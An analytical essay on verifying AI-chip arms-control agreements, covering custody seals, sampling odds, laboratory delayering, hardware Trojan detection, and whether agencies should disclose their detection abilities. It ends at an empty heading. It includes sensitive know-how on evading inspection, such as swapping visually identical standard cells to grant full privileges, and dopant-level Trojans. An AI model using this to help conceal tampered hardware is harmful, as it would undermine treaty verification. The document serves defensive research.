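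Once inspectors have picked a chip, both sides have to keep it in view or under seal until it reaches the laboratory. They can borrow methods for this from nuclear disarmament. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) lists electrical seals, mechanical seals and tags containing reflective particles, which American and European laboratories have tried in exercises. Many are simple devices that rely on physical randomness, as the reflective particles do, so nobody can break one and reproduce it.

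Both sides could read a chip's number as it leaves the rack, photograph the seal on its container and send people with it. At the laboratory, they would compare the seal with the photographs and read the number again before technicians make the first cut.

The Flashbots workshop pointed out that a chip's identity may depend on secrets that only a working chip can use, so inspectors can't use them to identify a chip after technicians have removed half its layers. A Prover accused of tampering could then say that the images came from some other chip. Continuous filming would help. The workshop also suggested that a watermark in the hardware might tie the remains to a manufacturer or a serial number, but it said this idea needed more work and did not arrive at a complete protocol.

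### What a clean sample says about the rest

Even with perfect custody, inspectors can only infer the condition of the remaining chips, and only because the Prover didn't know which chips they would take. If a perfect laboratory finds nothing wrong with 100 chips out of 100,000, inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3,000 of the remaining chips are altered, because a larger number would have shown up in the sample at least 95% of the time. With 300 clean chips, the limit falls to about 1,000. If only ten chips were altered, either sample would probably miss them all.

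It also helps to take chips that are doing real work. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) addresses a related problem, since inspectors need one warhead they know is real to compare others with. It proposes that they arrive unannounced at a missile site and pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile. The host and the inspectors then keep it in joint custody until it reaches the comparison site. A country is unlikely to keep fake warheads on the missiles it relies on. Similarly, a chip taken from a running server is better evidence than one from a storeroom, where the Prover could easily keep a supply of clean chips for inspectors.

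The comparison with warheads is limited because a fake warhead is useless as a weapon, so a state loses military capability by deploying one. A tampered AI chip may work just as well as an untampered one, and is more useful to the Prover. Finding a chip in service therefore shows that the Prover uses it, but doesn't make it more likely to be untampered.

### At the factory or in the data centre

Inspectors could sample chips as they leave the factory, once they are in use, or both. Factory sampling is simpler because new chips all pass through a few buildings, hold no customer data, and can be removed without interrupting a customer's work. A few chips from each production lot would also be enough to check for an altered template.

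Aarne and Petrie also propose sending each customer as random a collection of devices as possible, which makes factory sampling much more powerful. Suppose a Prover buys 1% of a factory's output and has bribed someone there to insert Trojans. For the Prover to receive 1,000 tampered chips, the factory would have to make about 100,000. Inspectors sampling one in 1,000 chips would pick about 100 of the tampered ones on average, so an attack this large would have almost no chance of succeeding if the laboratory could recognise the Trojan.

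The same measure helps a little against spies. A spy who wants one tampered chip in a particular customer's data centre can no longer send it there directly. If the customer buys 1% of the output, the spy would have to tamper with about 100 chips to expect one to arrive, which raises the chance that inspectors pick at least one tampered chip from 0.1% to 9.5%. Both calculations assume that the attacker hasn't also corrupted the process that assigns the chips. Aarne and Petrie regard the need to corrupt it as another obstacle.

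Inspecting a sample of chips at the factory cannot reveal tampering that happens after the rest have shipped, and those chips may spend years in a building that the Prover controls. A sample taken from the data centre can reveal tampering at any earlier stage, including during transport and after installation. However, the Prover loses the working chips in that sample, and will want to clear any confidential data from them before handing them over.

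### Destroying most of the copies

Sampling works poorly against a single altered device mainly because that device is one of so many. It works much better for a small set of identical instruments, because inspectors can destroy most of them. Nuclear verification specialists have developed this idea furthest, for the instruments that inspectors would use to confirm that an object is a real warhead.

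The country that owns the warhead, called the host, fears that such an instrument will record secrets about the warhead's design. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to approve fakes. Each side therefore wants to be the last to examine it in private, but only one can be.

Existing treaties let one side examine the inspection equipment. Under New START, the 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it or copies of it 30 days ahead. The host could take the equipment partly apart for up to eight hours with an inspector present, and the host stored it between visits. This protected the host's secrets but gave the host plenty of opportunity to tamper with the equipment.

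To satisfy both sides, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed that the two countries design the instrument together and that the host examine several finished copies until it trusts them all. The inspectors then choose one copy at random for the visit and one or more others to take home, where they can run any test they like. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares. The host has therefore approved whichever copy the inspectors use, and if it rigged many of the copies, the inspectors have probably taken a rigged one home. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) applies the same idea to neutron detectors. The host makes and measures a collection of them, and the inspectors use some and can take the others home to check the host's measurements.

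The roles can also be reversed, which would suit a Prover that must host the Verifier's monitoring equipment. In the 2019 warhead proposal, the inspectors supply *n* copies of an instrument, the host takes *n* − 2 of them apart, and they use the last two interchangeably. Inspectors who include two malicious copies escape discovery only if the host happens to leave those two intact, which has probability 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)]. With ten copies, that is one chance in 45. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) repeats the proposal.

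One malicious copy is harder to catch than two. It survives if it is one of the last two copies, which has probability 2/*n*, or 20% for ten copies. If a single bad instrument is enough to steal a secret, the host would need 40 copies to reduce the risk to 5%. Even with ten copies, though, the host has an 80% chance of catching it, while an inspector of AI chips would have to destroy 80,000 out of 100,000 to have the same chance of catching a single bad one.

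This remains a proposal. MacArthur and colleagues admit that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that people often invoke it although its practicalities "are not well understood". The host has to guard the copies from the time it approves them. The inspectors have to guard their choices inside a building the host controls, which is extremely difficult. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both countries are committed to the treaty, whereas deterrence is mainly for countries that may not be.

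Inspectors could use the method on the equipment that monitors the chips. For example, a passive optical splitter copies the light in a fibre without processing it, so technicians can confirm fairly easily that it contains no hidden electronics. If such parts are hot-swappable, meaning staff can replace them without shutting the system down, either side could demand one at short notice and send it to a laboratory. Suppose a data centre has 200 of these parts at an invented price of $500 each. Destroying 40 would give a 20% chance of catching a single altered part, and would cost $20,000 instead of $600 million.

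This only helps if the verification scheme can rely on those simple parts and treat the AI chips as untrusted. A spy's altered chip would still be in the building, but its data would have to get out past equipment that both sides had been able to take apart.

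## What a laboratory can find inside a chip

Once an altered chip reaches the laboratory, technicians still have to recognise the tampering. The most useful public evidence of how well they can do so comes from a test on four chips, the newest of which was several generations behind today's AI chips. The researchers found nearly all the changes they were looking for, but later work on the test's chip images showed that a more careful attacker could have chosen changes they would have missed.

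### From a sealed package to a list of mismatches

Technicians start by removing the package around the silicon. They can then strip the chip layer by layer from the front by polishing, etching or milling with an ion beam, and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope. The microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back out. They can instead thin the silicon from the back until they reach the lowest layers, which contain the transistors. This takes fewer steps but leaves most of the wiring unexamined.

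Each photograph covers a tiny area, so software joins thousands of them and lays the result over the reference design, usually a layout file, which is the drawing the factory uses to make the chip. Most of a digital chip consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as logic gates that designers reuse from a library. The layout file specifies which cell belongs in each position, and the software flags any position where the photograph doesn't match.

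An analyst then decides whether each mismatch is evidence of tampering, since dust, a polishing scratch or a bad join between two photographs can look like an alteration. The analyst can study the images again, but technicians can't rephotograph a layer they have already removed. If the attacker altered every chip on the production line, a second chip will have the same mismatch in the same place, but if the attacker altered only one, no other chip can confirm the finding.

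According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026), such methods take days to weeks per device and require specialised facilities and expert analysts.

### A blind test on four chips

In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues tried the method on chips from four manufacturing processes, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer details. One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips for his doctorate, so the team also had the design files.

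According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos changed the design files after the factory had made the chips, so the team didn't have to manufacture any Trojans. His colleagues then looked for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what he had changed or where. This is a fair substitute for tampering with the chips, since the comparison produces a mismatch either way.

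The team prepared the chips chemically and mechanically, took several thousand images of the lowest layers and found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 untouched cells among more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000.

In 24 of the 40 changes, Moos had swapped one standard cell for another. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) give the results for these swaps chip by chip and compare them with the results of a new method they ran on the same images.

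| Process | Swapped cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the 2026 method | False alarms by the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The 2023 team found all 16 of the other changes and 21 of the 24 swaps. On the 28 nm chip it found only three of the six swaps, but a sample that small is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. An analyst would also have had to rule out 343 false alarms to confirm those three.

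The Bochum researchers expected better images to help, and suggested working in a clean room with microscopes designed for photographing chips. They also thought machine learning might catch the changes they had missed.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues, who include some of the 2023 researchers, wanted to know whether better images would be enough. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, the tiny vertical connectors that appear as bright dots in the photographs. For each cell type, they lined up 50 copies and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. This removed much of the noise and left a clean pattern for comparing cell types.

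The 28 nm library had five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. The 90 and 40 nm libraries each had one such pair. The 65 nm library had none, although its closest pair scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. In most of the pairs, one cell produces the logical opposite of the other, so swapping them turns a 1 into a 0.

Cells of the same width with different functions also looked more alike in the newest process, with a mean similarity of 0.5 at 28 nm compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in more advanced processes, though they had data from only one 28 nm library.

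The new method found all 24 swaps from the original test, including the three that the 2023 team had missed. This is encouraging, but the researchers developed the method on the same images after the first results had appeared. The swaps were also fairly easy to find, because Moos had not chosen the cells for their similarity.

Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor, to see what a more careful attacker could do. Swapping three cells in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. They didn't manufacture the chips, but the existing dataset contained photographs of nearly all the cells involved. They concluded that an inspector with images of that quality would not see the change. However, running a program that tried a forbidden operation would reveal the change at once, and a Trojan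 that waited for a hidden trigger would need many more swaps.

For these reasons, 37 out of 40 is a poor estimate of the laboratory detection rate *d* against a skilled attacker. If a Trojan needs three swaps and the laboratory has an independent 50% chance of recognising each, the laboratory will notice at least one 87.5% of the time. But if all three swaps use cells with identical patterns, it will notice none of them, however many specimens it examines.

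Chip designers could prevent this by leaving out the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without them, its area grew by only 0.013%, its power use by 0.022% and its delays by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged in the design. Designers have to make this change before the factory makes the chip, so it can't help inspectors with chips already in data centres.

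For existing chips, inspectors could list the ambiguous cells and examine them by another method. The list could be long, since one of the identical pairs at 28 nm accounts for 5,727 cells on the test chip.

The computing is not the slow part at this scale. On a laptop, the 2026 analysis took about five hours for the 90 nm chip and 26 hours for the 28 nm chip. These times include a few hours of manual checking but exclude preparing and photographing the specimens.

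### Tampering that leaves the wiring unchanged

An attacker can also change the silicon without touching the wiring. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to control how each region of a transistor conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) showed that changing the type of dopant in existing transistors could weaken a random-number generator derived from one of Intel's designs. The altered circuit looks normal on every wiring layer. The paper claims that such Trojans resist most detection techniques, including detailed optical inspection and comparison with a "golden chip", one known to be clean.

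*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed by experiment that an electron microscope can find dopant changes. Becker and colleagues had assumed that the dopant types look the same under inspection, and people sometimes cite their work as proof that the changes can't be found this way.

Researchers tested a 180 nm chip with an array of cells whose functions depended only on their dopants. They polished the chip down to the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, and examined it with several instruments. They could barely distinguish the cells with an ordinary optical microscope. With an electron microscope, they saw clear differences in brightness and could tell apart all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon.

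The technique is called passive voltage contrast, and engineers already used it to find faults in chips. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it positively charged. Contacts connected to a large conductive region draw replacement electrons from it, so their voltage stays low and they look bright. Contacts with a poor supply of electrons stay charged, pull back some of the escaping electrons and look dark. The dopants determine which regions connect, so they also affect how bright the contacts look.

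At low magnification, photographing the contact layer takes about as many images as photographing a wiring layer. But Sugawara and colleagues needed four times the magnification to distinguish all four combinations, which means up to 16 times as many images. An inspection would also be harder than their experiment, because they had a special test chip and knew where the differences would be.

Dopant changes do not appear in ordinary images of the wiring, but a laboratory can reveal them by imaging the right layer under the right conditions. *CRESS* (2026), a study that scores how exposed chips are to attacks based on reverse engineering, still repeats the original claim that scanning electron microscopy cannot detect these changes. Yet it lists passive voltage contrast, which uses the same kind of microscope, as a countermeasure.

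Getting those conditions right takes skill. *Passive Voltage Contrast for Dopant Calibration* (Johnson, Arnold and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from engineers at Zeiss and Infineon, reports that the contrast depends very strongly on the microscope's settings, including its distance from the specimen. Another abstract, *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026), describes how specimens get contaminated when they pass through air between the milling machine and the microscope, and presents a system that combines the two. A laboratory with the right microscope could therefore still miss a dopant change because a technician used the wrong settings or let the specimen get dirty.

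### Whether the design itself is clean

The checks described so far only test whether the chip matches its design, so inspectors need a reference design they trust. Without a trusted baseline, Thummala and colleagues warn, interpreting the images becomes "subjective and error-prone".

The designer's layout file is the natural reference to compare a chip against, but the designer will want to keep it secret. Without the file, inspectors could compare the specimens with one another. This would expose a chip that the attacker altered individually, but not a change to the production templates, which would put the same Trojan in every specimen.

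Even a genuine layout file may contain a backdoor that the designer put there. Engineers write a chip's design in a hardware description language, which resembles computer code, and software converts this into gates and then into a layout. To rule out a backdoor, inspectors must match the scanned layout to the original code and then check the code itself. Baker and colleagues list this matching step as an open research problem.

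The Bochum work leaves this problem out because Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is clean. This excludes dishonest employees, compromised design software and circuits the designer bought from someone else. The assumption is reasonable for a company worried about its factory, but in an AI agreement, the designer may be in the Prover's own country and answer to its government.

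Researchers have built tools that look for Trojans in circuit descriptions. Sarihi and colleagues argue that most tests of these tools are too easy, because the sample circuits come with notes on the size and location of every Trojan, and developers can tune their tools to find those Trojans. The samples also include too few clean circuits, so a tool trained on them may learn to label almost every circuit as infected.

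A harder test used a mix of clean and infected circuits, with the gates rearranged in ways that didn't change what the original circuits did. Some infected circuits looked so similar to clean ones that the three detection tools tested often put them in the wrong category.

They also proposed a score for comparing tools. If FP is the share of clean circuits that a tool flags, FN is the share of infected circuits it passes, and *α* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, the score is

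(1 − FP) / (1/*α* + FN).

Suppose one tool flags 20% of clean circuits and misses 10% of infected ones, while another flags 5% and misses 30%. If a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm, the first tool scores better, at 4.0 to the second's 2.4. If the two mistakes are equally bad, both score about 0.73. A company that can reject a suspicious part would probably prefer the first tool, but a government deciding whether to accuse a rival has more reason to worry about false alarms.

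### Testing chips without destroying them

A quick test that leaves chips intact would let inspectors check many more of them. X-ray scans can reveal some irregularities in a chip's package, but seeing the circuits inside is much harder. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image, has so far needed a synchrotron to resolve enough detail. Few laboratories have one of these particle accelerators, which produce intense X-rays. Infrared imaging needs less equipment but gives less detail.

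Thummala and colleagues tried to detect tampering in microcontrollers, simple chips that run everything from appliances to industrial equipment, by measuring their power use. They recorded each device's power use while it performed a standard task. They then trained two neural networks on recordings from untampered devices. One learned to produce imitations, and the other learned to tell them from real recordings. The second network then served as the detector and flagged any device whose power use looked unusual.

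They present this as a step between basic functional tests and destructive analysis. A flagged device would go to the laboratory for closer examination.

Even a mediocre screening test could greatly improve on random sampling. Suppose one chip in a data centre of 100,000 is altered, and a screening test flags 80% of altered chips and 1% of honest ones. It will flag about 1,000 honest chips and probably the altered one. If inspectors destroy 250 of the flagged chips and the laboratory always recognises tampering in an altered chip, they have a 20% chance of catching the attacker. Without the test, they would have to destroy 20,000 chips for the same chance.

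These error rates are invented, and there is no reason to expect a method for microcontrollers to achieve them on AI chips. An AI chip uses far more power than a microcontroller, so a few altered transistors that stay inactive until triggered would hardly affect the total. The detector also has to learn from devices already known to be clean. Because inspectors would have to test all 100,000 chips, they would probably have to do so in the data centre, where the Prover controls the power supply and could interfere with the measurements.

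Power measurements do have one advantage over delayering: they may reveal altered firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. Someone can change firmware without changing the circuits a microscope would show.

### The dispute over the most advanced chips

Leading AI chips are made with processes labelled 5 nm or smaller, and none of the experiments above used such a chip. Researchers who write about AI verification therefore have to judge how far the results apply to these chips.

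Baker and colleagues think that delayering random samples could work if laboratories split the work and do it in parallel, or if they examine only a security module, a small part of the chip that handles tasks such as checking software at start-up. Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone can adequately check an advanced chip once it is finished. Naci Cankaya, who proposed using TSMC's records to identify chips, would avoid any scheme that relies on silicon both sides have to trust.

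A small module is appealing largely because it takes fewer images to inspect. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that one image at their lower magnification covers about 194 gates, so 77 images would cover an encryption circuit of 15,000 gates. They expected this ratio to hold for newer processes because higher magnification would offset the smaller gates. The table applies the ratio to an imaginary AI chip with 10 billion gates and a security module with one million. It assumes that a microscope takes one image per second and photographs a single layer.

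| | Images at 194 gates each | Time on one microscope | Time with 16 times as many images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | about 52 million | 600 days | 26 years |
| Security module | about 5,200 | 1.4 hours | 23 hours |

These figures are useful only for comparing the two rows. Newer microscopes can take much larger images, and a good part of an AI chip is repetitive memory, but a complete inspection has to cover dozens of layers.

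With 100 microscopes, the work would take six days instead of 600, but the microscopes can't all photograph the same specimen at once. A laboratory could cut the chip into pieces, at the risk of damaging the edges, or take 100 chips and examine a different hundredth of each.

Dividing the work among 100 chips works well against a Trojan that the factory put into every one of them. It works much less well against a Trojan in only a few chips, because the laboratory would have to examine the right part of the right chip. If such a Trojan is confined to one spot, destroying 100 chips and examining a hundredth of each is roughly as likely to find it as destroying one chip and examining all of it. Dividing the work therefore saves time, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of photography needed for a given chance of finding the Trojan.

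Inspectors can avoid most of this work by examining only the security module, provided that the rest of the chip can't defeat the module. For example, an untouched module that signs a log of the chip's computations is of little use if altered circuits elsewhere feed it false entries. Designers would have to isolate the module well and show inspectors how they did it. Baker and colleagues call for openly published, heavily checked designs for such security features, and list getting them into leading AI chips as a separate challenge.

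The two groups also differ on what counts as good enough. Baker and colleagues consider rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They propose six largely independent ways of verifying compliance, including whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, so delayering doesn't have to catch everything. They also expect that cheats could get around the methods based on chips and monitoring devices until research has advanced substantially. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it, in which case one compromised chip could do serious damage.

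A mediocre laboratory could be enough to deter the large-scale cheating that concerns Baker and colleagues. If the sample almost certainly includes an altered chip, the probability of catching the attacker is about *d*, the laboratory's chance of recognising an altered chip, or higher. A laboratory that recognises one Trojan in four would then deter an attacker with a deterrence threshold of 20%.

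The experiments support Harack and colleagues' doubts about inspecting chips already in use. Cells became harder to tell apart at 28 nm, and better photographs alone would not separate the identical pairs. Baker and colleagues have a stronger case for inspecting new chips with a small security module, because its designers could leave out the ambiguous cells and give inspectors the layout. This approach would require the manufacturer's cooperation years before the first inspection, and someone would still have to run a blind test on a module made in a leading-edge process.

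## Why it matters that the attacker does not know what inspectors can find

Specialists disagree about whether any laboratory can read the most advanced chips, and an attacker may be just as unsure. A security agency might have an unpublished imaging technique, or it might still be having trouble with dust contamination. The attacker's doubt sometimes helps the inspectors, but it can also make tampering more attractive.

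### Unknown draws and unknown laboratories

The attacker doesn't know which devices the inspectors will pick or how good the laboratory is at recognising tampering. If a treaty fixes the sampling rate *s*, the attacker can calculate the exact odds of a device being picked, and the outcome of each draw is random. The laboratory detection rate *d* depends on equipment and staff and is the same for every device. The attacker has no given odds for the value of *d*, so it has to judge for itself how high *d* is likely to be.

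A risk-neutral attacker cares only about its average result, so neither kind of uncertainty deters it by itself. For example, the attacker with *G* = 1 and *L* = 4 has a deterrence threshold *q\** of 20%. If it knows that the catch probability *q* is 15%, it expects 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 from tampering and goes ahead. If it instead thinks *q* is equally likely to be zero or 30%, it would gain 1 in the first case and lose 0.5 on average in the second, so it still expects 0.25. An agency that hides its abilities from this attacker therefore deters it no better than one that publishes a figure of 15%.

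Secrecy can still deter an attacker that dislikes not knowing the chance of detection or overestimates it. Ordinary risk aversion makes an attacker give more weight to failure, which lowers the chance of detection it will accept. But because a single operation either succeeds or fails, this effect is the same whether or not the attacker knows the odds.

Risk aversion matters more when a state runs several operations against the same laboratory. Suppose it runs ten, each with *G* = 1 and *L* = 4. If inspectors catch each one independently with a probability of 15%, the state gains 2.5 on average, and its chance of losing 20 or more is about 0.1%. If there is instead a 15% chance that the laboratory recognises all ten operations and an 85% chance that it recognises none, the average gain is still 2.5, but the state has a 15% chance of losing 40. A cautious government might refuse this second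 gamble even if it would accept the first.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the odds, as distinct from a dislike of bad odds. The standard example is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black, even though they have no reason to think either colour is more likely in the second.

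In the strictest form of the theory, people judge each option by the worst odds they consider possible. An attacker who thinks *q* lies between zero and 30% would then act as if it were 30%, expect to lose 0.5, and comply. A milder version puts some weight on the worst case and the rest on the best. Under this version, the same attacker complies if the worst case gets more than two thirds of the weight.

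A government may also be unsure what it risks by complying, because it can't tell whether its rival is cheating. If it judges both options by their worst case, it compares a loss of 3 from complying with a loss of 0.5 from tampering, and it tampers. Secrecy about the laboratory will deter such a government only if it is also reassured about what its rival is doing.

The attacker might also overestimate what the laboratory can find. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) describes a similar idea from criminology, that a temporary show of force works as a bluff because potential criminals keep overestimating the risk after the police have left. One criminologist recommended publicising crackdowns heavily and then secretly cutting back, but warned that the bluff could stop working if the police used it too often. The paper sets this theory aside because it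 requires people to be systematically wrong.

People may indeed misjudge probabilities systematically, though not always in the inspectors' favour. In the weighting that Saad and colleagues used for their Trojan game, people overweight probabilities below about 37% and underweight higher ones. This makes rare inspections more frightening, but it also makes the most determined attackers harder to deter. If deterring an attacker would otherwise take an 80% chance of detection, it now takes about 93%.

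The simulations also show that the side with the more distorted view does worse. An attacker who badly misjudged the buyer's choice of tests kept inserting the most damaging Trojan, and the buyer caught it every time. When the buyer had the more distorted view, its average result fell by about 76%. These players were unsure which tests the buyer would run but knew that each test worked, so the results apply to uncertainty about *d* only by analogy.

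### One laboratory examines every sample

A risk-neutral attacker cares about the average *q*, which can be much lower than the *q* for a laboratory of average ability. Suppose that inspectors sample 1% of devices and the attacker has altered 1,000. If the laboratory is known to have a 50% chance of recognising tampering in each altered chip, independently of the others (*d* = 0.5), *q* is about 99%, because the sample will include about ten altered devices. If the laboratory is instead equally likely to recognise all such tampering (*d* = 1) or none of it (*d* = 0), the average *d* is still 0.5, but the average *q* falls to about 50%.

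This is because a large attack gives even a mediocre laboratory many chances to detect the tampering. Raising *d* from 0.5 to 1 increases *q* by less than one percentage point, while reducing it to zero lowers *q* by 99 percentage points. The attacker therefore gains much more from the possibility that the laboratory cannot detect the tampering than it loses from the possibility that the laboratory is excellent.

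The table shows how *q* changes as the attacker becomes less sure about the laboratory. The average *d* is 0.5 in every row, and where the table gives two values, the attacker considers them equally likely.

| What the attacker believes about *d* | *q* with 1 altered device | *q* with 100 | *q* with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.5% | 38% | 96% |
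| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.5% | 35% | 82% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.5% | 32% | 50% |

Uncertainty about what the laboratory can detect makes no difference to a spy who alters one device, since inspectors would examine it at most once. It matters most for large-scale cheating, where random sampling otherwise works best. An attacker with a threshold of 70% would not alter 1,000 chips under any of the first three beliefs but would under the last.

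The inspectors could raise the 50% in the bottom row by convincing the attacker that the laboratory can recognise at least some altered chips, but not by destroying more chips. If the attacker believed that even the worst possible laboratory would recognise one altered chip in ten, *q* for 1,000 altered chips would rise from 50% to 82%. Evidence that the laboratory doesn't fail completely is therefore far more useful to the inspectors than evidence that it is excellent.

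A second laboratory can also help. If each laboratory is equally likely to recognise all tampering or none, and they succeed or fail independently, there is a 75% chance that at least one will recognise it. But laboratories tend to read the same papers and buy the same microscopes, so they may miss the same tampering. A second laboratory would add more if it used a different method from the first.

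### Whether to reveal what the laboratory can do

Whether an agency should reveal its abilities depends on how likely detection must be to deter the attacker. In a simplified example, the agency is equally likely to catch all tampering or none, and the attacker knows these odds. The agency discloses its ability honestly, if at all, and the attacker believes what it discloses.

| Attacker's threshold | Agency keeps its ability secret | Agency discloses its ability |
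|---|---|---|
| *q\** = 0.2 | Always deters | Deters only if the agency is capable |
| *q\** = 0.7 | Never deters | Deters only if the agency is capable |

Under secrecy, the attacker acts on a *q* of 0.5, which meets a threshold of 0.2 but not one of 0.7. Secrecy helps a weak agency because the attacker thinks it might be strong, and hurts a strong agency for the opposite reason.

At a threshold of 0.7, disclosure doesn't reduce undetected tampering. Under either policy, the attacker succeeds whenever the agency can't detect tampering, which is half the time. When the agency can detect it, the attacker tampers and is caught if the agency keeps its capability secret, but doesn't tamper if the agency discloses it. Disclosure therefore helps by preventing a crisis between the two states over a violation.

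Agencies rarely know an attacker's threshold. In this illustration, disclosure deters half the time whatever the threshold is, so secrecy is better only if the threshold is more likely than not to be below 50%. A government with much to lose from exposure and little to gain from cheating might have a threshold that low. This is less likely for a government in a close AI race, where modest changes in the value of winning raised the required *q* from about 40% to 86%.

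Economists have found a similar pattern for uncertainty about who will be checked. Eeckhout and colleagues imagine 100 citizens, half of whom would never commit a crime and half of whom would unless they were certain of getting caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% risk, and all the potential criminals offend. If the police instead announce that they will check all 50 citizens with brown eyes and nobody else, the potential criminals with brown eyes obey the law, and the crime rate falls from a half to a quarter.

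In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) applies the same logic to exams. Teachers who want to motivate students who find learning hard should announce exactly what the test will cover. If the test could cover anything, each topic would be too unlikely to appear for those students to study it. Lazear's scheme leaves the rest of the syllabus untested, but Eeckhout and colleagues argue that it is generally better to keep some checks on the neglected part. They also argue that police never need more than two levels of checking to minimise crime.

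Inspectors who could achieve a *q* of only 50% in each of two data centres might therefore announce that they will concentrate on one. At that data centre, this would deter an attacker with a threshold of 70%, but only if the attacker couldn't move its forbidden work to the other. Eeckhout and colleagues rely on the same condition, since their citizens can't change their eye colour, but a Prover with two data centres probably can move its work.

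An attacker can also change the Trojan. Both studies assume that checks work, so neither considers what happens when an agency explains how it recognises tampering. If a laboratory announced that it could find altered wiring but not altered dopants, an attacker would alter the dopants. A laboratory could avoid this by publishing its blind-test score without saying which Trojans the test contained.

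### Saying more than nothing and less than everything

Agencies can sometimes do better than either silence or full disclosure. Bayesian persuasion is the study of how someone with private information can influence another person's decision by committing in advance to a rule about what to reveal. In an example from *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2022), a driver will park illegally if she thinks the chance of a penalty is below one third, and the city has only enough inspectors to make the chance one quarter.

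If the city says nothing, the driver always parks illegally. If it always tells her truthfully whether an inspector is nearby, it deters her a quarter of the time. The best rule is to announce a high risk whenever an inspector is nearby and also two thirds of the time when none is. The city then announces a high risk three quarters of the time, and an inspector is nearby in a third of those cases. That is just enough to deter her whenever she hears the announcement, so the city deters her three quarters of the time.

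The agency in the illustration could use a similar rule against an attacker with a threshold of 70%. It always says it is capable when it is, and when it isn't, it claims to be capable three times in seven and otherwise admits that it isn't. A claim to be capable is then true 70% of the time, which is just enough to deter the attacker. This rule deters the attacker 71% of the time, compared with 50% under full disclosure and zero under secrecy. Against an attacker with a threshold of 20%, the agency doesn't need such a rule, because secrecy already deters every time.

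The rule works only if the attacker knows it and believes that the agency will follow it. Hernández and Neeman think this is reasonable for a city, which would lose its power to deter future drivers if it were caught breaking its own rule. But a laboratory's ability to detect tampering changes slowly, so the agency might make only one announcement in several years and have no record for anybody to check. An agency that could not detect tampering would be tempted to claim every time that it could, and a sensible attacker would then ignore the claim.

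An independent tester could supply the missing commitment by giving the laboratory a blind test and publishing only whether it passed. The test would be one that a capable laboratory always passes and an incapable one passes three times in seven. If the test were any easier, a pass would not deter this attacker. If it were harder, incapable laboratories would fail more often, and each failure would reveal to the attacker that the laboratory is incapable.

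In Hernández and Neeman's model, however, the city can't benefit from making its own resources less predictable just to have something to send messages about. By the same logic, an agency with a good laboratory has no reason to make it unreliable.

### When silence looks like weakness

An attacker may also draw conclusions from an agency's silence. In the parking example, the city's other message is that enforcement is "as usual". A driver who understands the city's rule then knows that no inspector is nearby, and parks. Saying nothing about a laboratory could similarly encourage an attacker to tamper with the hardware.

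Suppose that the attacker's threshold is 70% and that a capable agency could prove its ability without any downside. It would do so, because the attacker would not be deterred without proof. The attacker can work this out, so if the agency offers no proof, the attacker infers that it is incapable. The attacker's estimate of *q* then drops from 50% to zero, and secrecy no longer protects an incapable agency, even against an attacker with a much lower threshold.

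This argument is weaker if capable agencies have their own reasons for silence, as intelligence services usually do. Demonstrating a technique helps attackers avoid it, and the same microscope may be useful for investigations unrelated to the treaty. Attackers learn little from silence if strong and weak agencies would both keep quiet. An international inspectorate that has to justify its budget to member states has fewer reasons to hide a success, so its silence would probably do more damage to deterrence.

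A laboratory could also show that it can detect tampering without revealing its methods. The Prover might give the laboratory 20 chips and ask it to identify the altered ones. But if the Prover had made the alterations itself, it would learn which ones the laboratory missed. A neutral party could instead prepare the chips and keep the details secret, if both states trusted it.

### How attackers learn

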